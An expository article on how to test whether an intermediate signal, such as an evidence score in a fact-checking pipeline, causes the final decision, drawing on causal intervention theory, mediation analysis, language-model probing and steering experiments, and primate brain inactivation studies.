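# Testing whether an intermediate signal causes a pipeline's final decision

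## Pipelines, intermediate signals and the question of cause

A decision pipeline is a system that reaches a decision through successive stages, each of which passes its output to the next. Automated fact-checking is a common example. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes its simplest form, in which a retriever finds the documents most relevant to a claim and a verifier decides whether they support it, refute it or leave it unresolved. Other designs add stages between these two. An intermediate signal is anything the pipeline produces between the input and the final decision, such as a retrieved document, a checklist, a summary or a score (a number or grade that sums up the evidence).

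An intermediate signal can agree with a pipeline's final decision nearly every time without causing it. People who work with pipelines still tend to treat the signal as the reason for the decision. A reviewer who finds a low score next to a rejection will usually conclude that the claim failed because of the score and would have passed with a higher one.

A pipeline that checks product claims might receive the statement that a water filter removes 99% of lead, together with two laboratory reports. A scorer reads the reports and gives the evidence a score S, either high (S = 1) or low (S = 0). A decider then accepts the claim (Y = 1) or rejects it (Y = 0). The decider receives the score, and in many designs it also receives the original material. In the pipeline of *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), for instance, the final stage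 uses the original claim as well as the sub-claims and evidence from earlier stages. Such a decider could base its verdict on the score, or it could judge the reports independently and reach the same view as the scorer.

### Observing a score and setting one

The usual example is a barometer. Falling atmospheric pressure moves the dial and also brings storms, so the dial predicts storms well, but turning it by hand doesn't change the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains more generally that if two things are correlated only because they share a cause, the correlation disappears when someone sets one of them independently of that cause.

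Setting a signal from outside, instead of observing the value it takes, is an intervention. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(S = s) for it. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y = 1 | S = 1) is the acceptance rate among cases that happened to receive a high score. P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) is the acceptance rate that would result if someone overwrote every score with a 1. The causal effect of the score, on average over cases, is then the difference between two settings:

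P(Y = 1 | do(S = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(S = 0))

In a formal model, an intervention replaces the rule that normally produces one variable and leaves every other rule alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill. If the knob is on high and someone forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the knob stays on high. An intervention can affect only variables downstream of the one it sets. In the same way, overwriting a score may change the decision, but it cannot change the laboratory reports.

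Not every edit to a score counts as a clean intervention. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed four conditions, which carry over to a pipeline fairly directly:

1. The experimenter's value must replace the scorer's value completely.
2. The edit must not reach the decision by some other path, as it would if it left a visible note that someone had altered the score.
3. Whatever determines which cases get which score must not itself sway the decision. An experimenter who raises scores only where the reports look convincing will find that acceptances follow high scores, whether or not the decider uses them.
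4. Everything else that bears on the decision, apart from what the score itself changes further on, must keep the value it had.

A causal diagram records such relations with arrows, one from each direct cause to its effect. Let T stand for the strength of the text, with T = 1 if the reports back the claim and T = 0 if they do not. There is an arrow from T to the score S, because the scorer works from the reports. The dispute is over whether there is also an arrow from S to the decision Y. If there is, the text affects the decision through the score, along the path T → S → Y, and the score is a mediator. An arrow from T to Y would be a direct route, which bypasses the score. A diagram may contain both routes.

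These arrows mean more than those on an engineer's flow chart, which show only that the decider receives the score. A causal arrow from S to Y requires that intervening to change S changes Y for at least some setting of the other variables. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on twelve language models, which wrote a checklist or similar structure and then gave a decision. The researchers edited the structure, kept the input fixed and asked for the decision again. On the fact-checking benchmark AVeriTeC, decisions matched the models' own checklists about 72% of the time, but they matched both before and after the edit only about 49% of the time. The gap largely closed when an external tool computed the decision from the checklist.

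### Three pipelines with the same logs

A small numerical example makes the difficulty exact. Suppose that the text is strong in half of all cases, and that the score matches the text 90% of the time, for strong and weak texts alike. Half of all scores are then high, and among the cases with a high score, the share with a strong text is

P(T = 1 | S = 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

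By the same reasoning, 10% of the cases with a low score have a strong text. Suppose three pipelines share this scorer and differ only in the decider.

In **pipeline A**, the decider reads only the score. It accepts with probability 0.9 if S = 1 and 0.1 if S = 0.

In **pipeline B** the decider ignores the score, reads the reports itself and accepts exactly when T = 1.

**Pipeline C** handles a randomly chosen half of the cases as A does and the other half as B does. The assignment is fixed, so the same case is always handled the same way.

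The acceptance rates at each score follow quickly. For A they are 90% and 10% by construction. For B, acceptance at a high score happens whenever a high-scoring case has a strong text, which is 90% of the time, and acceptance at a low score happens 10% of the time. C averages two pipelines that agree, so it gives 90% and 10% as well. Out of 1,000 cases, all three pipelines would be expected to leave this record:

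| | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score (500 cases) | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Low score (500 cases) | 50 | 450 | 10% |

The 50 rejections at a high score have different causes in the two pipelines, but no column in the table shows this. In pipeline A, the decider rejects one high-scoring case in ten by chance. In pipeline B, the scorer gave high scores to 50 weak texts, which the decider then correctly rejected.

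When every score is overwritten with 1, pipeline A accepts 90% of the texts, and when every score is overwritten with 0, it accepts 10%. Pipeline B still accepts 50% in both cases, because half of the texts are strong regardless of what the score field contains. Pipeline C accepts 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% when the scores are set to 1, and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% when they are set to 0.

| Pipeline | Arrows into Y | Acceptance under do(S = 1) | Acceptance under do(S = 0) | Average effect of S |
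|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | from S | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| B | from T | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| C | from S and T | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

In pipeline C, half of the cases move by 80 points and the rest do not move, so no case moves by the average of 40. This is one reason to ask what kind of causal effect a claim about a score concerns.

Pipeline B has the same structure as a medical example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman's occasional potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on other days. If an outside intervention determines whether she eats one, the probability is 0.26 either way. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a simpler version, in which X and Y are both exact copies of a hidden variable U that equals 1 with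 probability p. Observing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, while setting X = 1 leaves the probability of Y = 1 at p. Pipeline B would behave this way, with p = 0.5, if its scorer never made a mistake.

### Why more logs do not settle it

With a million logged cases, an analyst could estimate the 90% figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But A, B and C all share that figure, so a more precise estimate would not help tell them apart. The score has an effect of 80 points in one of A and B and 0 in the other, so any single estimate of its effect from these logs alone would be wrong by at least 40 points for one of them.

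Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, proved a bound of much the same form. They consider every model that fits the observed data perfectly and find the two whose predictions about interventions differ most. A method that learns from observation alone has a worst-case expected error of at least half that difference. More data of the same sort does not remove the difference when it concerns situations that never arise in ordinary operation.

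The point also holds outside pipelines. Sales records can show that people who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss. But *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that the records alone cannot show what would happen if the shop doubled the price, because customers would react to the change. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) arrange causal questions in three layers, which are seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. They prove that data from one layer almost always, in a precise mathematical sense, leave questions at the higher layers open, though some special systems are exceptions. But according to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), without assumptions about the system, the observed distribution never determines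 the results of all interventions.

Assumptions and richer logs can both help. If the logs also recorded T, an analyst could use ordinary records to tell the three pipelines apart by looking at cases where the scorer was wrong. Among weak texts with a high score, pipeline A accepts 90%, B accepts none and C accepts 45%. The analyst could also recover the causal effect by comparing acceptance rates for high and low scores separately among strong and weak texts, then averaging the two differences.

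That calculation depends on T capturing everything in the input that influences both the score and the decision. T does so in the example by stipulation, but nobody has such a column for a real pipeline. The operator built the scorer because the strength of evidence is hard to measure, and a human rating of the same reports would also be imperfect. Suppose the human rater overlooks a reassuring summary page that affects both the score and the decision. The score and decision will then remain correlated among cases with the same rating, even if the decider never uses the score. But the operator has an advantage over the meteorologist with the barometer and most social scientists, because the operator can usually overwrite the field that contains the score.

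### Four operations on a pipeline

Experiments of this kind combine four operations, and each answers a different question.

A *baseline run* is a run of the unmodified pipeline, repeated to learn how much its decisions vary on their own. Pipeline A needs baseline runs because its decider draws at random, so the water-filter claim may pass on one run and fail on the next with the same score. Someone who changed the score between the two runs could easily mistake a chance reversal for an effect of the edit.

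*Ablation* removes the signal, or the information in it, to test whether the decision depends on having that information at all. The experimenter can switch the scorer off, so that the decider falls back on whatever rule handles a missing score, or leave the scorer in place and overwrite its output with one fixed value. In either case, the outcome to measure is the decision, not whether the later stages still run smoothly. For example, when *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) degraded the evidence in a multi-stage pipeline, outputs conformed better to the required format while the stages did worse at the tasks that needed the evidence.

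*Matched replacement* replaces a case's signal with the signal from another case that is alike in every relevant way except the feature under test. Because the decider still receives an ordinary score, this tests whether its decision depends on what the score conveys. An ablation might show only that the decider reacts to a missing or unusual value.

*Replay* restores a recorded pre-decision state, which is everything that can affect the rest of the pipeline just before the step under test, and runs the pipeline from there. To test whether the score alone makes a difference, an experimenter can restore the same state twice and change the score in only one copy. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a simple form of replay to compare models. Its pipeline stores the five most relevant sentences for each of 2,035 claims, and every later model reads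 from that store, so differences in performance cannot come from retrieval. A replay of the water-filter case would have to restore the score, the two laboratory reports that pipeline B bases its decision on, and, for pipeline C, the assignment that determines how it handles the case.

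## What exactly is claimed to cause the decision

The sentence "the evidence score drives the decision" can mean at least four things, and one may be true of a pipeline when another is false.

Saying that the score causes the decision can mean that the scoring stage has to be present. In pipeline B, the decider ignores the score. Suppose the operator adds a rule that rejects any case with an empty score field. Switching the scorer off then cuts acceptance from 50% to zero, although no decision depends on whether the field holds a 1 or a 0.

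The sentence can also mean that changing the field's value from 0 to 1 changes at least some decisions. This is true of pipeline A, where the average effect is 80 points, and of pipeline C, where it is 40.

A stronger claim is that the evidence affects the decision through the score. This requires the score to depend on the evidence as well as affect the decision. If a fault made pipeline A's scorer assign scores by coin toss, overwriting them would still shift acceptance by 80 points, but better laboratory reports would no longer help a claim pass.

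Claiming that the score is the main influence requires measuring both what the score contributes and what everything else contributes. This comparison is difficult for pipeline C, where the score affects only half of the cases.

### The number, the evidence and the module

The word "score" is also ambiguous. It may refer to the number in the field, the evidence that the number summarizes, or the module that produces it. If the maker of the water filter submits a better laboratory test and the claim passes with a higher score, the evidence has changed, and the claim would have passed in pipeline B too. Replacing the scorer with a newer model changes the module, which may alter thousands of scores and the comments that accompany them. Only overwriting the field changes the number by itself.

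Some summary numbers can't be changed on their own. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol, so a doctor can't raise it without raising at least one of them. Because the kinds affect the heart differently, raising the total has no single effect. A pipeline's score can usually be changed on its own because it is stored in a separate field. But if the decider also receives a checklist with three of ten items ticked, changing the resulting score from 3 to 8 creates a record that the scorer could never have produced. The experimenter then has to choose between editing only the score and editing the checklist too, which test different claims.

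Claims about the module need a stated alternative. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022) describes a long-running dispute over which variables can count as causes. One influential view accepts only treatments, because only they allow a well-defined intervention, while a growing number of researchers favour a more liberal rule. A replicator doesn't need to settle this dispute, but "the scorer causes the decisions" doesn't describe an experiment until someone specifies what would replace the scorer, such as nothing, last year's scorer, or one that gives every case the same score.

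### Total, direct and indirect effects

Medicine has the same problem of dividing an effect between routes. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of working out how much of the reduction in heart attack risk from quitting smoking comes by a route that does not involve high blood pressure. The epidemiologists Robins and Greenland studied how to separate such routes in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992). Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) adopted their definition of a direct effect and renamed it "natural".

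The definitions need some notation. Y(t) is the decision that a case would receive if someone set its text to t, where 0 is weak and 1 is strong. Y(t, s) is the decision if someone set the text to t and the score to s. S(t) is the score that the scorer would give to text t, and E stands for the average. For a change of the text from weak to strong, the effects are:

Total effect: TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

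Controlled direct effect at score s: CDE(s) = E[Y(1, s)] − E[Y(0, s)]

Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y(1, S(0))] − E[Y(0)]

Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y(0, S(1))] − E[Y(0)]

The controlled direct effect is the change in the decision when an experimenter strengthens the text and holds the score field at the same value for every case. The natural direct effect is the change when the experimenter strengthens the text but each case keeps the score its weak version would have received. The natural indirect effect is the change when the text stays weak but gets the score its strong version would have received. There is no controlled indirect effect, because isolating it would require blocking the direct route from text to decision, and that route has no intermediate variable to hold constant.

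Pearl connects the natural direct effect to employment law. An American court held that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Because this test keeps each person's own qualifications instead of assigning everyone the same ones, it concerns the natural direct effect, not the controlled one.

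In pipeline A, a strong text gets a high score 90% of the time, so the decider accepts it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For a weak text, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The total effect is the difference, 0.64. The decider would also accept a weak text with probability 0.82 if the text had a strong text's score, because the decider receives only the score. The whole 0.64 is therefore indirect.

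Pipeline B has a total effect of 1.00, all of it direct. Each figure for pipeline C is the average of the corresponding figures for the other two pipelines.

| Pipeline | Acceptance, weak text | Acceptance, strong text | Total effect | Through S | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

In pipeline A, strengthening the text raises the chance of acceptance by 0.64, while overwriting the scores raises it by 0.80. The first effect is smaller because stronger text raises the chance of a high score from 10% to 90%, a gain of 0.8, and a high score raises the chance of acceptance by 0.8, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Someone who reports "the effect of the score" should therefore say whether they changed the score or the text.

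In pipeline C, 0.32 of the total effect of 0.82 (39%) passes through the score, so by this measure the score isn't the main influence. That percentage depends on the scorer as well as the decider. If the scorer never erred, the indirect effect would be 0.40 out of 0.90 (44%), even though the decider hadn't changed.

The direct and indirect effects in the table add up to the total because, in each case, the score matters equally for weak and strong texts. When it doesn't, they may not add up. Suppose a decider accepts a text only if it is strong and its score is high. The total effect is 0.90, because a strong text gets a high score 90% of the time and a weak text is never accepted. The natural direct effect is only 0.10, the chance that a weak text would have received a high score. The natural indirect effect is zero, because a weak text is rejected whatever its score. The two effects therefore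 sum to 0.80 less than the total.

The experimenter can find the missing part by measuring the indirect effect on strong texts instead. Giving a strong text the score of a weak one lowers acceptance from 0.90 to 0.10, a loss of 0.80. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows that the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total when one is measured with the strong text as background and the other with the weak text. A report that gives a single "percentage through the score" should state which background it used.

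Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect, because that effect is defined with aspirin held at its untreated level of zero. It does have a controlled direct effect when aspirin is held present.

The effects of different causal routes can also cancel out. The contraceptive pill may promote blood clots directly but also reduce them by preventing pregnancy, which promotes clots. If the two effects were exactly equal, giving women the pill would not change the number of clots, even though the pill would still act along both routes. *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* (Woodward, 2007) distinguishes total causes from direct causes. In this example, the pill is not a total cause of clots, because no intervention on the pill alone changes their number.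 It is still a direct cause, because changing it would change the number of clots if another intervention held pregnancy fixed.

Woodward defines a direct cause only relative to a chosen set of variables. The direct effect in pipeline B is therefore direct only in that it bypasses S. If the decider drafts notes on the reports before giving a verdict, adding those notes to the diagram could make the effect indirect, passing through the notes.

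### When an edit counts as an intervention

All of these effects assume that someone can set a variable cleanly, as Woodward and Hitchcock's four conditions require. In the philosophers Baumgartner and Drouet's paraphrase, Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) defines an intervention on a variable X with respect to the outcome under study, Y.

An edit is clean with respect to a particular outcome Y. For example, adding a paragraph of comment beside the score might slow the pipeline without changing any verdict. That edit could be clean for an experiment on verdicts but useless for one on running time.

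Suppose the scorer writes "Score: 0. No independent test." An experimenter replaces this with "Score: 1. Both laboratories followed a recognised protocol, and their results agree closely." The edit changes the number, but it also adds a statement about the evidence and makes the message longer and more confident. Woodward's conditions locate the trouble:

1. The new value replaces the old one completely, provided that no copy of the original score survives elsewhere in what the decider receives.
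2. The edit has another route to the decision, because the comment might persuade the decider even if the number did not. This condition fails.
3. A lottery can settle which cases get the edit, so this condition is easy to meet.
4. Other causes of the decision should stay as they were. The comment may be one of them, and the edit rewrote it, so this condition fails too.

Suppose pipeline B's decider wrongly accepted a fifth of the weak texts whenever the score came with a long comment. If an experimenter replaced short messages containing a 0 with long messages containing a 1, acceptance would rise from 50% to 60%. The score would appear to have a 10-percentage-point effect, even though its value had none. Philosophers call an intervention that changes several variables at once "fat-handed".

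To separate the score's effect from the comment's, the experimenter can change a single character in a fixed template, which keeps the length and wording the same. Where that isn't possible, the experimenter can vary the score and the comment independently and test all four combinations. In the faulty pipeline B, acceptance would then be 50% with a short comment and 60% with a long one, at either score, so the comment would evidently be the cause.

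An experimenter might instead define the signal as the whole message. The original edit is then a valid intervention and the 10 points are a true effect, but the claim is no longer about the score.

### Why mediation is hard to measure in people

Much of the literature on direct and indirect effects comes from medicine and the social sciences, where researchers cannot restore a person to an earlier state. For instance, the natural direct effect of a drug depends on how a patient would fare with the drug but with the aspirin intake they would have had without it. Researchers never observe that combination. Pearl notes that they also cannot find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take with the drug, because giving the patient the drug removes them from the untreated group.

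Researchers usually run a single experiment in which they randomise the treatment and record the mediator. Imai and colleagues discuss a study by Brader and colleagues (2008) in which some participants read a negative news story about immigration with a picture of a Latino man. Average anxiety was 0.60 in that group and 0.33 among the other participants, and average opposition to immigration was 0.82 against 0.64. An unrecorded trait might make people both anxious and opposed, so these differences don't show that anxiety produced the opposition. To rule this out, the researchers have to assume that anxiety is as good as random among people who read the same story and share the same recorded characteristics. Without this assumption, when the mediator and outcome each take two values, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero, so researchers can't tell from the experiment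 whether the effect is positive or negative.

Showing in one experiment that the treatment affects the mediator, and in another that the mediator affects the outcome, does not establish the indirect effect of the treatment through the mediator. This "causal chain" approach can even get the sign wrong. *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, 2022) gives an example in which both average effects are +0.2 but the indirect effect is −0.2.

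A set of 100 pipeline cases can reproduce these figures. In 40 cases, the decider accepts only low scores, and a stronger text raises the score in 30 of them and lowers it in 10. In the other 60, the text doesn't affect the score, and the decider accepts only high scores. Strengthening the text therefore has a net positive effect on the score of 20 points. Raising the score helps 60 cases and hurts 40, also a net gain of 20 points. But through its effect on the score, a stronger text moves 30 cases from acceptance to rejection and 10 the other way, a net loss of 20 points. A team that benchmarks the scorer and the decider separately, and finds that both respond in the right direction on average, could miss this loss.

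Imai and colleagues propose two better designs for mediators that researchers can set directly. In the *parallel design*, researchers randomly split the participants into two experiments, randomising only the treatment in one and both the treatment and the mediator in the other. The design depends on consistency, meaning that a mediator value has the same effect whether it arose naturally or an experimenter imposed it. To get a single figure for the indirect effect, researchers also need to assume that, for each individual, the mediator has the same effect with and without the treatment. It isn't enough for this to be true on average, because Imai and colleagues construct a population in which it is, and the formula gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1.

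The *crossover design* puts each participant through both conditions. In the first period, the researchers randomise the treatment and record the mediator and the outcome. In the second, they switch the treatment but hold the mediator at its recorded value, which directly produces the missing combination of one treatment with the mediator value from the other. Robins and Greenland showed that a crossover trial that randomises only the exposure cannot separate the effects without special assumptions, so controlling the mediator is essential. The design still requires consistency and no carryover from the first period to the second.

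Imai and colleagues suggest applying it to hiring. Researchers would send out real résumés from African American applicants, then send the same résumés under names that sound white. An employer who received both versions might notice, so the researchers would send them to different, randomly matched employers.

### What a restorable pipeline changes

An operator who can restore a pipeline's earlier state can run the crossover design on the same case, without finding a matched employer. The operator records the score of a weak text, restores the state, then enters a strong text while holding the score at its recorded value. The pipeline's next decision shows how it handles a strong text with a weak text's score. Because the operator can produce this combination directly, they don't need to assume that the score matters equally for weak and strong texts.

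A complete restore also removes carry-over. Carry-over can return if a cache or conversation history survives from the first run, or if the provider updates the decider's model between runs. For random assignment, the operator needs only a random number generator.

Restoring a saved state doesn't ensure that the rest of the decider's input is consistent with an imposed score. If the decider receives the same characters in the same place, it cannot distinguish an imposed 1 from one that the scorer wrote. But a comment that contradicts the new score, or a log entry that records the edit, would make the input different from what the decider would receive if the scorer had written the 1. Knoch and colleagues (2006) took similar care in a study that used magnetic pulses to alter brain activity during a bargaining game. Every participant wore the same apparatus, and none knew whether it was really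 stimulating them.

Imai and colleagues also assume that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. A pipeline that accepts the 100 highest-scoring claims each day breaks this assumption, even if the state of a single case is restored, because raising one claim's score can push another out of the top 100.

The scorer may also draw scores at random, in which case a weak text has no single score for the operator to hold fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes the natural direct effect as the effect of changing the treatment while the mediator still arises at random from its baseline distribution, which fits this case. For the water filter, the operator would score the weak reports many times and give each strong report a score drawn from those results. According to the same paper, the effect has empirical meaning only if researchers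 make clear how they would carry out such interventions.

The text is the hardest variable to set. In the example, T switches from 0 to 1 and nothing else changes. But turning a weak laboratory report into a strong one requires new sentences, which will also change its length, detail and tone, and the decider may respond to any of these. Restoring the state does not remove these differences. An operator who cannot change the report's strength alone can still test whether the value of the score matters, because that test leaves the reports unchanged.

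### What to write down before the first run

According to Woodward, people who want to control an outcome need to know more than whether X causes Y. They need to know which interventions on X change Y, how they change it and in what circumstances. A replicator should therefore put the claim in writing before running anything, with these items:

1. The signal. This should say whether it is the number alone, the number with its comment, or the module that writes both.
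2. The values compared. If the decider accepts any score of 7 or more out of 10, raising a score from 3 to 5 does nothing, while raising it from 6 to 8 reverses the verdict. "A higher score" doesn't tell a replicator which of these to try.
3. The decision, including how to count an answer such as "unresolved" and whether the outcome is one verdict or the acceptance rate over repeated runs.
4. The population of cases. If pipeline C assigned all claims about household goods to its score-reading half, a sample of those claims would show an effect of 80 points, twice the average for the whole pipeline.
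5. The pipeline version, with the models, prompts and settings of every stage. A new decider may use the same score differently.
6. The direction of the effect and the smallest size that matters. A team that picks the size after seeing the results can always set it just below whatever effect it found.

For pipeline C, a complete statement might be: "In version 2.1, among product claims with two laboratory reports, changing only the score field from 0 to 1 raises the acceptance rate by at least 10 percentage points." This is true of pipeline C, where the rate rises by 40 points, but it would be false of pipeline B. A claim that the evidence acts through the score needs a separate statement that compares weak reports with strong ones and specifies the score as the route.

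## Why predicting the decision is not enough

A score can predict a decision without causing it. In pipeline B, the score predicts 90% of the decisions but causes none of them, because the text causes both. A signal can also predict a decision it doesn't cause for reasons other than a common cause. After writing down its claim about a score, a team will often start by checking its logs for prediction, because that takes almost no work, but the causal claim needs a separate test.

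The signal may reflect a decision that the pipeline has already made. Suppose a language model settles on a verdict while it processes the laboratory reports, and is then required to write a score before the verdict. The score appears first in the log even though the verdict determined it. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brain cells whose activity correlates with an animal's choices. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* points out that researchers often take this correlation as a sign that the cells contribute to the choice, but it may come from signals that travel back down to them.

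The choice of which cases stay in the log can also create a correlation between score and decision. Suppose a scorer assigns high or low scores by coin toss, and the decider ignores them and accepts half of the claims. Out of 1,000 claims, about 250 fall into each combination of score and verdict. If reviewers then remove four-fifths of the cases where score and verdict disagree for manual checking, the log keeps 250 accepted and 50 rejected claims with high scores, and 50 accepted and 250 rejected claims with low scores. The acceptance rate in the log is then 83% for high scores and 17% for low scores, although the score and the decision are unrelated.

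Finally, a signal may reflect some other event that happens at the same time as the decision. A detailed example comes from research on language models.

### Reading answers from hidden states

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it produces the next token. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states partway through its written reasoning. If a probe succeeds, they often conclude that the model has already decided.

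Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined whether a probe that appears to detect a model's decision might instead be detecting the candidate's name the model is about to write. Just before the model writes that name, its hidden state must contain whatever is needed to produce it.

The researchers used synthetic puzzles called DecisionDepth, in which several candidate answers appear in the same role and in random order, so nothing in the wording reveals the right one. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, reasoned in writing and solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles. It often named a wrong candidate, or distractor, before it named the right one. The researchers took the model's hidden state just before it first named a distractor and trained two probes of the same design on it, one to predict the name about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. They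 repeated the test with a model from another family, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a public set of logic puzzles called Logical Deduction.

| Model and task | Cases | Next name (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) | .696 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) | .575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | .705 (.211) | .166 (.173) | .511 |

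Chance is higher for the next name because a distractor is never the right answer, which leaves one fewer candidate to guess from. The gap accounts for this by comparing how far each probe exceeds its own chance level. In the first row it is (.966 − .234) − (.221 − .186), or about .70. The final-answer probe's excess of .035 was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The Logical Deduction result is weaker evidence because too few cases met the original rule, so the researchers instead used a set that includes positions after the model had named the answer.

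On DecisionDepth, the probe could read the final answer mainly when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was right 18.2% of the time, which is chance level. Its accuracy was 85.7% one token before the answer appeared and 38.9% two tokens after. Testing only the last token before the answer would therefore make the decision appear settled.

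A probe might also miss an answer signal. To check this, Han and Kim's team added an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states and retrained the probe. With Qwen3.5-4B, the probe scored .975 at full signal strength, .317 at a tenth and .249 at a thirtieth, all above the .221 it had scored on the unmodified states. So the probe could detect at least this kind of signal. The hidden states may still have contained a weaker answer signal, or one in a different form.

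The researchers kept only puzzles that the model solved, so its final answer was always correct. That makes it impossible to tell whether a signal reflects what the model will say or what is true. A further experiment included the failures, and its main result was the opposite. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark after extended reasoning, and the probe received all the hidden states up to the position being tested. Across 467 questions, the probe for the next option letter beat its baseline by .230, and the probe for the final answer beat its own by .628. The final-answer probe still had a margin of .402 before the model had mentioned any option letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

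The two experiments use different models, tasks, positions and probes, and Han and colleagues could not determine which difference reversed the order. They tried to test both tasks on each of two models, but the probes for the next name did not train reliably on DecisionDepth. They warn against treating a probe's failure to train as evidence that the information is absent. The strong result for Qwen3-8B also does not show when the model committed to an answer, or whether changing what the probe detected would change that answer.

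### From reading a state to changing it

Han and colleagues used steering to test whether the decoded information controls what the model writes. A language model computes its hidden state in successive layers, and they altered the state at layer 20 in the direction that most shifted the probe's prediction toward another candidate. The replay itself worked, reproducing the original next mention in 99.75% of cases when nothing was altered.

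They had also planned a check of the steering method: steering towards a different candidate should change the final answer when applied at the point where the model writes it. It changed the answer in none of 400 cases. The steering did have some effect, since applying it at distractor positions changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. But a method that can't change the answer even where the model writes it can't show whether an earlier state matters. The researchers called the result uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion in either direction. Without the check, they could have reported that the decoded signal has no effect.

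They then ran an exploratory experiment with a cruder edit that replaced the whole layer-20 state. When the model was about to name candidate B, they put in the state from just before it named candidate C in the same reasoning.

| What replaced the state before a mention of B | Model named C next | Model named B next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .000 | .998 |
| State from before a mention of C | .700 | .277 |
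| State from a random position | .086 | .524 |
| State from before another mention of B | .006 | .982 |
| Noise of equal size | .003 | .990 |

In the comparisons, noise of the same size hardly changed the next name, so the size of the disturbance cannot explain the .700. A state from another mention of B left B in place, so moving a state from one position to another wasn't enough to change the name.

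The swap provides causal evidence only about the next name. The final answer changed in .005 of the swapped cases, compared with .003 with no swap. The researchers had not decided in advance how large a change would matter, so they don't treat this result as proof that the final answer is insensitive to the swap. They also caution that the swap's success is largely expected, because a complete state from just before a name has to contain the information later layers use to write it.

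### Silencing a brain area that tracks decisions

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared prediction with intervention in two areas of the monkey brain. The monkeys watched a moving pattern and reported its overall direction by looking at one of two targets. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), activity gradually rises or falls while the animal watches, much as a running total of the evidence would.

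The researchers measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the animal's choice when the stimulus stayed the same. On this measure, called choice probability, 0.5 means no relation. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so anyone judging by prediction alone would have picked LIP as the area that drives the decision.

They then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses neurons, and recorded from the tissue to confirm that it had worked. Silencing MT in six sessions cut the animals' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions cut it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.16), and didn't shift the choices towards either target. In a separate task, where the animals were free to look at either of two targets, the same LIP injections made them choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area about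 9% less often, so the drug could change behaviour. Katz and colleagues suggested that the activity in LIP might be feedback from a decision computed elsewhere.

They looked for signs that other brain areas were compensating and found none, either within sessions or across them. Six years later, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find such signs, in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue in four monkeys and looked at the first 100 trials separately. In those trials, all four animals chose the target on the side opposite the silenced tissue less often. In most sessions this bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by the 500th, although the neurons stayed silent. In the three animals that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

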